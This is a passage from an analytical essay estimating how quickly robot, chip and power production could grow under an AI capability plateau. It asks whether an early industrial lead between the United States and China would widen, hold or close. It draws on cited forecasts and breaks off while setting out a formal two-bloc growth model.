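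An AI can be generally intelligent and still be bad at physical work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that leading language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, though they can complete real tasks by supervising a controller trained for that robot. AI could therefore plateau at a level where it can design excellent factories but can't do the wiring in them.

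Buyers are treating humanoids as promising but unproven. Companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's report of figures from the market researcher Counterpoint. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places. Tesla began making its Optimus robot in California in October, and customers might receive some in 2027, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

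### How fast could robot production grow?

If robots became good enough for most manual work, demand for them would be almost unlimited, but manufacturers would still have to build them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how long that would take with human engineers and workers in charge, starting from production in 2025 and its recent growth.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
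| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Growth in humanoid robots looks fast because it started from almost nothing, and much of the demand has come from researchers and marketing departments. Four-legged robots are a better guide to practical demand because people buy them for inspection and security work. Chinese manufacturers have cut the price of the simplest four-legged models to about $1,600.

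Denain and Rivière then looked at cases where wars suddenly increased demand for complicated goods. The figures below show the factor by which production grew each year, before and after the shock.

| Case | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
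| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Suppose a similar shock hit at the end of 2027, when the world might be making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling production every nine months, which is a multiplier of about 2.5. After three years, production would be between

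200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

and

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million

humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million. A robot that could replace a worker might attract more money than any of these wartime products did, but a wartime government can also order car factories to make tanks.

The time it takes to build factories is one limit on how fast robot production can grow. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, based on Tesla's Shanghai plant. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant takes only six to ten months, so the West could avoid much of the delay at first. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000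 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, which is a small workforce for a large country.

Gears are a tighter limit. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so a robot needs a reducer, a precise gearbox that trades speed for force, at each major joint. A fairly simple humanoid uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of each type would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other customers bought any. That is 30 times humanoid output in 2025 but only about eight times the rate of shipments in the third quarter of 2026. Robots with dexterous hands need many more small gears. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such designs could triple the number of reducers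 per robot.

The gear shortage would slow growth for a few years but probably wouldn't stop it. Gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect production of reducers to quadruple by 2030 under current plans and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock. Their ranges for yearly production at the end of 2030 combine the limits on gears and factories, and again assume a shock at the end of 2027.

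| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Would need unusual success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

These numbers suggest that Binder's timetable for the American economy, in which the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year, may be somewhat too fast. If humanoid production reached 10 million a year after three years and kept tripling, manufacturers would have built about 27 million by the end of the fourth year. If it reached 3 million a year and then doubled every year, they would have built fewer than 9 million. These totals are for the whole world, whereas Binder's figure is for the United States alone. Denain and Rivière leave out the effect of robots helping to build more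 robots, which would speed up production, but mainly after the first few million are at work.

The robots' speed matters as much as their number. A robot that works around the clock works as many hours as about four employees. If it works at a quarter of human speed, it replaces only one, so a country needs four times as many robots for the same result.

### What more chips would buy

If AI reasoning has reached a ceiling, more chips mean more copies of the existing models. Binder's figure of more than a hundred workers replaced per server comes from a short calculation. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30,000 trillion calculations a second. If matching a brain takes 1,000 trillion, the server can run 30 brains at once. It also works all 8,760 hours of the year, and an employee works about 2,000, so

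workers replaced = 30 × 8,760 / 2,000 ≈ 131

Each server costs $425,000, or about $3,200 per worker replaced, and uses about 12 kilowatts, or roughly 90 watts per worker. A one-gigawatt data centre could hold 83,000 servers, which would cost about $35 billion and do the mental work of 11 million people. If matching a brain takes a hundred times more computation, which is within the range of serious estimates, the same data centre would replace only 110,000 people.

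Even if the extra copies were no smarter than a competent analyst, they could do more than office work. They could run simulated experiments and choose the most promising designs for laboratories to test, though the testing would still take time and equipment. They could also examine data that nobody has time to look at now. An intelligence agency with enough chips could study every satellite image of a rival's ports, and a factory owner could monitor the sound and temperature of every machine to catch faults early.

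Robots also need chips to control them. One server can control about 30 robots that work day and night, since each uses its share of the server continuously. Ten million robots would need about 330,000 servers containing 2.7 million AI chips. The servers would cost around $140 billion and use 4 gigawatts. The robots' bodies would cost $300 billion at Binder's central price and use another 10 gigawatts. Without the servers, the bodies would be useless unless they could run on much simpler controllers.

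### Would chip factories hold up everything else?

Companies can build data centres quickly when they have power and chips. In 2024 xAI set up a large one in an existing factory building in Memphis in about four months, although a new site usually takes one to two years. Chip factories take much longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached full-scale production there at the end of 2024.

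Advanced chip factories also depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it. ASML itself relies on a small number of specialised suppliers. A country can't double its output of the best chips by building more factories unless it can also get the machines to put in them.

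Readers of Binder's calculations have argued over whether this would slow the whole economy. One objected that cutting-edge chipmaking is so complex and has such long lead times that extra spending might not make it grow fast enough. This reader thought the shortage might come after the economy's fourth doubling rather than its first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them and start new plants early. Binder conceded, however, that the industry tables might not show such a bottleneck.

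Starting early is hard. If a chip factory takes three years to build and demand doubles every year, chipmakers must begin work today on factories for eight times today's demand. Governments might order that in an arms race, but a private company would risk bankruptcy if demand grew more slowly than forecast. Binder's argument is stronger for an economy that has already been growing rapidly for years than for the first few years of rapid growth.

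A third participant suggested considering the most advanced chips separately, since manufacturers could expand production of older designs much more easily. This seems to me the most useful point in the exchange, because making up for a shortage of advanced chips with older ones would require more power.

If older chips used five times as much electricity for the same work, controlling ten million robots would take 20 gigawatts instead of 4. A large country could supply that. Controlling 300 million robots would take 600 gigawatts, and better chips would then be worth almost any price. Lithography therefore looks unlikely to prevent the first few doublings but could well limit the later ones.

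### Oil, copper and power stations

Poorer metal ores would hardly slow growth at first. Mining costs rise roughly in proportion to the amount of rock processed, and copper is the most worrying of the common metals. Binder estimates that the poorest ore worth mining would fall from about 0.5 per cent copper today to 0.25 per cent in an economy five times larger, which would double the equipment needed per ton of copper. In an economy ten times larger than today's, the figure would approach 0.1 per cent. Below that level, copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron, which matters most for machinery, is plentiful. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that poorer ores reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

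Oil is a more serious problem. The world has used about half of its 3,100 billion recoverable barrels. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion. A fivefold expansion would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger. Coal would last longer still, and a government that believed it was in a race might burn it even though burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

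Replacing fossil fuels takes a lot of equipment, which slows growth. With today's production methods and wartime working hours, the growth rate Binder calculates falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 if nuclear power supplies all the energy, and to 0.45 if solar panels with four hours of battery storage do. The 0.45 figure overstates growth with solar power because, as Binder accepts, four hours of storage won't last through the night.

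These results suggest that Binder's combined growth rate of 0.59 per year is somewhat high. Binder accounts for the end of fossil fuels only by doubling the cost of mining and drilling, which slows growth much less than replacing the whole energy supply. Applying the same construction delays to the all-electric economy gives a growth rate of roughly 0.40 to 0.44 per year, or a doubling time of about 1.6 to 1.7 years instead of 1.2. A country could delay this slowdown by using gas and coal for the first few doublings.

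Power would be the slowest part of an all-electric economy to reproduce. Binder measures this with the payback time, the time an industry needs to produce enough to replace its own equipment and everything that went into it. A solar panel that takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. The growth rate can't be higher than one divided by the payback time. The payback time is about 19 days for a steelworks but about 1.6 years for solar power built with current methods, which limits growth to 0.64 a year.

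Better designs could let solar power grow much faster. Today's solar panels have glass and frames so they can survive 25 years outdoors. In Forethought's podcast *how fast is post agi growth*, Binder instead proposes a cheap, disposable plastic film that robots would roll out over the ground and staple down, with iron-air batteries supplying power at night. It would last one year and generate the energy used to make it in about ten days, even with power lines 1,000 kilometres long. After including the factories and the delays in building them, Binder estimates that energy production could double in ten days to a month.

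That figure is the limit of what known physics allows and is of little use as a forecast. The panels need perovskite, a light-absorbing material that manufacturers don't yet use at scale, and the batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours but not for a year. Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than solar film and might well hold back growth once power was cheap. AI researchers of fixed ability could still develop some of these designs, so energy may become less of a constraint as a contest goes on.

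### Who has the robots, the power and the chips?

China is far ahead in most of the physical inputs. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with a little over 30,000 in the United States and 27,000 in Germany, according to *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a 2026 guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Chinese companies held nearly 90 per cent of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025. Two of them sold more than 5,000 each, while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. The parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much as those for a Chinese one.

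In 2024 China also added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with 51 in the United States and about 20 in Germany. Most of the new Chinese capacity and much of the new American capacity was solar and wind, which produce much less over a year than their maximum. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The servers and bodies of ten million robots would use about 14 gigawatts, roughly a thirtieth of the capacity China added that year.

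China also leads the United States in general industry. It accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing output, and the United States for about a sixth. Chinese shipyards build more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, and American yards build well under 1 per cent. Counting America's allies makes the gap much smaller. South Korea and Japan build most of the remaining ships, Germany and Japan make advanced machine tools, and Japanese companies have long made the precision reducers that robots need.

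In computing, by contrast, the United States leads. It had perhaps three-quarters of the capacity in the world's known large AI data centres in 2025, with China a distant second. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan, using Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory. The American lead in chips therefore depends on allies, and the most important factories are about 160 kilometres from the coast of China, which claims Taiwan.

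### When the chips and the factories have different owners

A country with most of the chips and few robots could automate its offices and laboratories long before its building sites. It would have a vast number of AI engineers designing machines it lacked the factories to make. A country with most of the robots and few chips would not have enough computing power to control them. Neither could begin an industrial explosion at full speed without trading with the other or building what it lacked.

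The American shortage looks quicker to fix than China's in some respects. Companies can convert a car plant to make robots within a year and expand the supply of gears over several years, whereas China would have to reproduce the world's most complicated manufacturing chain to make the best chips. But a robot factory needs thousands of suppliers, and many of them are in China. Chinese companies make 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets used in robot and drone motors, according to RUSI. China also has plentiful electricity, so it can partly make up for its less efficient chips by running more of them.

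Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell extreme ultraviolet lithography machines there. In 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China a less powerful chip designed to comply with earlier rules, then reversed the decision a few months later.

The controls have not kept Chinese AI far behind in quality. In late 2026 the strongest public models were still American, but the best Chinese ones were only some months behind, which is a small gap after four years of restrictions. The RUSI commentary goes too far when it cites Stanford University's AI Index for the view that China has essentially closed the gap with less than 5 per cent of America's private investment in AI. Chinese developers have made their models more efficient because they lack the newest chips.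 They have also trained them on the answers of American models, which export controls on hardware can't prevent.

Controls on chips might matter more after AI ability plateaus than they have so far. A Chinese company that copies an American model gets similar ability, but it still needs the servers to run a hundred million instances of it. Once rivals had equally good AI, a shortage of chips would be a direct disadvantage.

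China's restrictions have had quicker visible effects. It has been tightening its export controls on rare earths, the metals in those magnets, since 2025. Delayed shipments nearly stopped production at German car suppliers, and Tesla's work on Optimus came to a halt. A robot maker can't finish motors of the usual design without magnets, while a company that can't get new AI chips can keep using its old ones. The United States and its allies could reduce this dependence by using weaker magnets or motors without rare earths, but their machines would be heavier or less capable until new mines and magnet factories opened.

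## Does an early lead in production widen, hold or close?

Suppose one country overcomes its shortages and fully automates production h years before its nearest rival. If the two economies start at the same size and grow at the same steady rate, the leader's output will exceed the follower's by a factor of

2^(h/T)

where T is the doubling time. Binder gives the simplest example, in which a two-year head start and yearly doubling mean four times the production. Five years after the leader begins, it makes 32 times as much as it did at the start and the follower makes 8 times as much. After ten years the figures are 1,024 and 256. The leader's surplus in tons of steel has become enormous, but it is still only four times as big as its rival.

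The value of a head start depends heavily on the doubling time. The table gives the leader's output as a multiple of the follower's.

| Doubling time | Half-year head start | One-year head start | Two-year head start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 8 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.7 years | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 2.2 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The top two rows span the range that Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives for production methods suited to robots. The bottom two use the earlier estimates for an economy without fossil fuels and for one where people choose how much to save. People who expect a two-year lead to be overwhelming are therefore assuming a doubling time of well under a year.

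Countries start at different sizes, and a head start multiplies the initial ratio between their outputs. China's manufacturing output is about 1.8 times America's. If output doubles every year once growth begins, the United States would need a head start of about ten months to match China, and a two-year head start would make its output 2.2 times China's. The same two years would make China's output about seven times America's.

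A lasting difference in growth rates can outweigh a head start. If one economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year and another at 0.50, the first gains a factor of about 2.5 on the second in ten years. A follower with that advantage would close a twofold lead in less than eight years.

The lead also takes years to appear, because each economy has to rebuild itself around making machines. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, utilities double after 4.3 years and quadruple after 6.2 if plants keep their present hours and new equipment works immediately. After about six years, a leader with a two-year head start has quadrupled while the follower, in its fifth year, has nearly doubled, so the leader is about twice as large as the follower. Reaching that point takes about seven years on the slower timetable used earlier, with half of output reinvested and half-year construction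 delays. Running every plant around the clock would cut the time to about two and a half years, but only if construction took no time. The lead would open much sooner in machinery and metals, which expand first.

### When larger economies grow faster

The ratio need not stay fixed if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to output, which gives

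Y = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets the pace. Take two economies of sizes 2 and 1, with k at 1/40. At first they grow by 5 and 2.5 per cent a year. After ten years the larger one has reached 4 and the smaller 1.33, so the ratio has risen from 2 to 3. After eighteen years they are at 20 and 1.82, a ratio of 11. In year twenty the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so something must slow it down before then.

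Accelerating growth also turns a fixed lead in time into a larger gap in output. ChatGDP, a newsletter on economic development, compares this to the Tour de France. When cyclists reach a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows, even though the second rider is still the same number of seconds behind. In the newsletter's model, AI takes 15 years to automate the leading economies, and developing countries follow ten years later. After 25 years, average incomes in those countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

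An early lead in production closes if both economies reach the same limit to growth. If shortages of land, energy or ore capped both at a hundred times their original size, a leader that doubled every year would reach the cap after 6.6 years. A follower growing at the same rate, two years behind, would reach it two years later. The leader would have been four times as large for only a few years, though a country with more land and ore would have a higher cap.

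### Does growth accelerate if AI has stopped improving?

If the design of robots and the way they are made don't change, their number grows at a constant rate. *The Industrial Explosion* adds that making robots twice as easy to build would double that rate. This doesn't require smarter AI, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collected, costs halved after one to ten doublings of production in chemicals, one to two and a half in hardware, and about three in the economy as a whole. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling, but they are a famous exception. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

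Research by AIs of fixed ability leads to a similar figure. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, technology in the long run grows 0.31 times as fast as research effort, so it doubles once for every 3.2 doublings of research effort. The two figures probably rest on the same long-run American data, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either. Still, both imply that growth would accelerate even if AI did not improve in quality.

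A head start could widen greatly if growth speeds up as production expands. Suppose the stock of machines initially takes a year to double, and its growth rate doubles with every eightfold increase in the stock. The leader would have 64 times its original stock after 3.2 years, compared with six years under steady growth. A follower two years behind, which had to learn everything for itself, would then have less than three times its original stock. The leader would have about 23 times as many machines as the follower, compared with 4 times as many under steady growth.

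Construction delays would weaken this acceleration. In Part 3 of Binder's series, delays much shorter than the doubling time slow growth only slightly, but once delays are longer than the doubling time, further savings on equipment barely raise the growth rate. In the earlier example of an economy with a half-year delay, growth was 0.59 a year. Making all its equipment twice as productive raises that to 0.98, and making it eight times as productive raises it to 2.2, less than four times the original rate. The cost data also come from a world where human engineers were redesigning the products, and nobody knows how far practice and fixed-ability AI could lower costs along the same curves.

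Tasks that still needed people would slow it further, as in Jones and Tonetti's forecasts. A plateau world would probably still have some acceleration, strongest in the middle years, after robots become common and before factories are being built about as fast as physics allows. The leader's advantage would then grow for a time, as long as the leader kept its improvements to itself.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

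Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on this question argues that if growth accelerates, the country with the largest economy could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. For that to happen within a useful time, output would have to double every couple of years, compared with roughly every thirty in recent history.

Trade among the other countries is the first obstacle to a widening American lead. The United States produces a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded with one another, they could count as a single economy with the remaining three-quarters, and they would pull away instead. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial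 Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Britain's industrial rise is only a loose comparison. Britain started with a small share of world production, and its rise took generations, during which most of the world did not industrialise. If AI capability plateaued, the leader's main rival would have AI of the same quality and would know exactly what industrial and computing capacity it lacked.

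No country can make everything it needs, so leaving the world economy would reduce its output. If the United States were cut off from ASML, it would have to work out how to build lithography machines before it could make more of the best chips. Forethought imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Since both sides would lose the same proportion, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover its losses in about nineteen months. The leading country could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to obtain trade terms that let it keep increasing its lead.

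This reply works for output in general but less well for particular goods. The calculation assumes that both sides suffer by the same factor, but a country that loses its supply of magnets or lithography machines may be unable to build robots, whatever else it produces. The supplier of such a good can also bargain for a large share of the profits from automation, or wait and deal with the follower.

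A more unusual worry is that a coalition's success would set a precedent for splitting it. If 51 people out of a hundred can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first coalition. Forethought suggests four answers and finds two compelling. Members of a bloc may share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group could claim against the others, and a single country's government can stop half of its own economy from breaking away. The second answer is sound, but allies who shared an ideology have often competed later, so a bloc might be harder to hold together than a country.

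All of this depends on growth accelerating. With steady growth, a bloc that has 60 per cent of world output and cuts itself off will still have 60 per cent in twenty years. A leader could also outgrow everyone else if the others did not automate. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicted growth of tens of per cent a year and said that within at most a decade the leaders' output would "trounce" that of the countries behind. If two economies started equal and one grew at 30 per cent a year while the other grew at an ordinary 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times as large after ten years. This calculation assumes that the slower country has no robots, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to a rival two years behind.

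### Copying

Forethought is least sure of the part of its argument about the spread of technology. The leader has to invent its products, while followers can buy them, take them apart and copy them. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques that American companies had developed. A single graph published when OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, made it much easier to build something similar. Robots would be even harder to protect from copying, since any buyer could take one apart.

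Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. In Forethought's example, American AI directs workers and existing machinery in Germany, because most of the world's factories and factory workers are outside the United States. American and German companies both profit, but the first generation of robots is in Germany and builds the next generation there. Washington could forbid such deals, but America would then be poorer and lose business to Chinese suppliers. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely attempt would be an American-led bloc extending its export controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in one country might also try.

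Kokotajlo expected secrets to last longer than this. He argued in 2019 that, since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of the others in technology could have conquered them. If AI made progress 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, and at 100 times faster, four months would be. Leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, because people would still be doing them. A project could use everyone else's published ideas and keep its own secret, so it could stay ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb.

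The same reasoning suggests that secrecy would become easier as machines replaced staff. A laboratory run by AI systems has few engineers for a spy to bribe, and its owner may be able to stop the systems from leaking. A follower with only human engineers might need months to copy a product that was already out of date. At a plateau, though, the follower has equally good AI. If machines can design a new motor a hundred times faster than people, they can probably figure out how a captured one works at least as fast, since they start with more clues. Secrecy would still help a leader that sold little abroad, but it would be much less powerful because the difference in speed would mostly disappear.

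Kokotajlo later found a different flaw, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 300 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 a year, the rival is three years behind. If progress becomes ten times faster, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months.

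His analogy is two identical cars joining a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap remains three seconds. If 90 per cent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind, representing public discoveries, that blows on both cars, the distance grows slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start might win, but withdrew the general argument.

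A lead in factories is less exposed to this problem. A follower that copies a robot's design overnight still lacks the leader's ten million robots. In the example of accelerating growth above, the leader has 6.4 times its original stock when the follower starts. If the follower copies every improvement from that day on, both stocks grow at the same rate and the ratio between them stays at 6.4. If it copies nothing, the ratio climbs past 20. So the spread of knowledge stops the lead from widening but doesn't close it.

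To catch up, the follower has to grow faster than the leader. It could save more of its output, buy robots and machine tools from the leader's companies, or avoid some of the leader's early mistakes by starting with better designs. Buying machines is the most direct option and also the easiest for the leader to prevent, because a shipment of robots is much easier to spot than a stolen design file.

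### What happened to Britain's lead

Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Other countries industrialised, and Britain never came close to ruling the world, although it acquired an enormous empire. Kokotajlo responds to this example by arguing that technology leaks more from an entire economy than from one AI project. That would make a lead in automated production harder to keep, since such production would involve the whole economy.

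Countries that did not industrialise, by contrast, fell further behind. In 1800 output per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's, according to the newsletter ChatGDP. It is now about a twenty-fifth, even though the steam engine, electricity and the computer have long been public knowledge. The newsletter cites research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. New inventions now reach poor countries sooner, and the internet arrived there about six years later than in rich ones. But the gap in how intensively countries use a technology once it has arrived has been widening.

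In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers treats the Industrial Revolution as a possible precedent for AI, but does not cover full automation. The Council also notes that poorer countries have been catching up for the past 25 years. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2025, partly because of fast growth elsewhere and partly because Germany and others grew slowly even for rich countries. Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology.

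Catch-up growth is the best evidence that leads close, but it may depend on conditions that full automation removes. Today a country with few machines per worker gains the most from each extra machine. Once machines replace workers, an extra machine adds about as much in a rich country as in a poor one, so the follower loses that advantage. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft of the ChatGDP essay, argued that the few countries that caught up did so by selling goods made with cheap labour and reinvesting what they earned, and that robots would remove this option.

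These difficulties are much worse for Mali than for China or the United States. ChatGDP predicts that poor countries will automate late because their workers are cheap and capital is expensive. In its model, the delay is the number of times machine costs must halve before machines are worthwhile, multiplied by the time each halving takes. If costs halve every three years, a country where machines are ten times less competitive with workers is delayed by about ten years. China has lower wages than the United States but already installs more industrial robots than any other country, and a government afraid of its rival would not wait for wages to justify automation. History therefore suggests that most countries would fall far behind while two or three great powers stayed within a small multiple of one another.

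### Would an authoritarian state build faster?

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a regime could lose the race to develop AI and still achieve industrial dominance. The idea draws on an older belief about dictatorships, expressed by the columnist Tom Friedman, who wrote that a single party like China's "can just impose" difficult but important policies (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Does democracy boost economic growth?*, 2014).

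The historical record does not support this as a general rule. Project Syndicate's *The Myth of Authoritarian Growth* points out that for every authoritarian country that has grown rapidly, several have floundered. MIT Technology Review's *Democracy dividend* describes a study by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that countries that became democracies had 20 per cent higher output after 25 years than they would otherwise have had. Acemoglu attributes part of the difference to democracies' investment in health and other things that make people more productive.

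However, 20 per cent over 25 years is about 0.7 per cent a year, which is tiny compared with the growth rates considered here. Workers' health would also matter less in an economy that didn't need workers. The share of output that a government can divert from consumption to new factories matters more, and Binder's transition model gives an idea of how much. With half-year construction delays and plants running around the clock, an economy that saves half its output quadruples its utilities in 6.6 years. One that saves 30 per cent needs 8.5 years, so the extra saving has nearly the same effect as a two-year head start.

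Dictatorships may find it easier to hold down consumption for that long, but democracies have also done it when they felt threatened. American tank production grew faster than Soviet production in the Second World War, though the Soviet Union was fighting on its own territory. A dictatorship would probably have its clearest advantage in the first years of a build-out, before a democratic rival felt threatened. It could take land for power lines, overrule local objections and order banks to lend while its rival was still holding planning inquiries. But the same freedom would let it invest heavily in the wrong kind of factory, because nobody would be in a position to point out the mistake.

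### Could a company do it?

Forethought also considers whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world, which it finds unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company could not buy enough even if it spent $1 trillion a year. But if it acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories and doubled that capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, the time this example assumes a competitor needs to match its AI.

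Davidson estimates an initial doubling time of about a year, which is twelve times too slow for the plan. He later revised the essay to give the company better chances, because a burst of software progress might give it far superior AI by then. If AI plateaus, the company can't gain that advantage. It also loses the monopoly the plan depends on, because competitors have equally good AI from the beginning.

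The company's only remaining advantage is a small head start in building. After two years of yearly doubling, its $1 trillion becomes $4 trillion. The rest of the world could then erase the lead by turning just 1 per cent of its capital to the same purpose. The company would also need its government to tolerate a private industrial base that could produce arms on a national scale. Christiano, who had doubted that a firm could gain a decisive advantage, told Kokotajlo that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to gain one. Kokotajlo replied that he had never imagined a company at war with the United States, but one that gained control of the government through lobbying and activism. In that case, the industrial leader would again be a country.

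### Resources beyond the Earth

A leader could also enlarge its share by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. Forethought doubts that this alone would turn a modest lead into a dominant one. A country with 60 per cent of world output might collect 60 per cent of the new resources and be no stronger relative to other countries than before. If other countries expected the leader to take everything, they would have good reason to interfere, unless it could convince them that it would leave them alone.

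The shares could be much less equal if early arrivals keep others out. In *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a podcast episode from Forethought (2026), Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. The first country to build industry in space could occupy scarce orbits, learn from more attempts, and make equipment there instead of launching it from Earth. Parrack and Davidson ask whether such a lead could compensate for China pulling ahead on Earth.

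A two-year head start probably would not give the United States enough time to secure a lasting lead by building industry in space. The first machines would have to be launched from Earth, and China, with more factories, could build more machines and rockets once it caught up in rocket design. Launch capacity would help the United States most if it came early enough to deny China access to orbit, but China could respond by attacking the launch sites.

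## What does a formal model of two competing blocs show?

Copying tends to close a lead in production, while learning and reinvestment tend to widen it. Sytsma combined these effects in one set of equations for two blocs, a leader and a follower, to find out when a short head start becomes a decisive economic advantage. A decisive advantage is a self-reinforcing lead that grows until no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter.

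The definition depends on whether the gap is growing or shrinking, so a leader ten times richer than its rival has no decisive economic advantage if copying and investment are steadily closing the gap. A leader only 30 per cent richer may have one if the gap keeps growing.

### How the model works

Each bloc makes a single good, and its output is

Y = K^α × (X × (H + ηA))^(1 − α)

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, H is the number of human workers and A is the amount of AI labour. One unit of AI labour does the work of η people, where η ranges from 1 to 16. The upper limit assumes that AI works around the clock and is four times as efficient as a person. X is technology, which raises the productivity of people and AI equally, and α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. AI can do every job that people can, so a shortage of human workers never limits output.

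The rest of the model deals only with ratios between the blocs, measured in logarithms. A gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and a gap of 1.39 means four times as much. If x is the gap in technology, z the gap in how widely each bloc uses AI, and k the gap in capital per person, the gap in income per person is

y = α × k + (1 − α) × (x + z)

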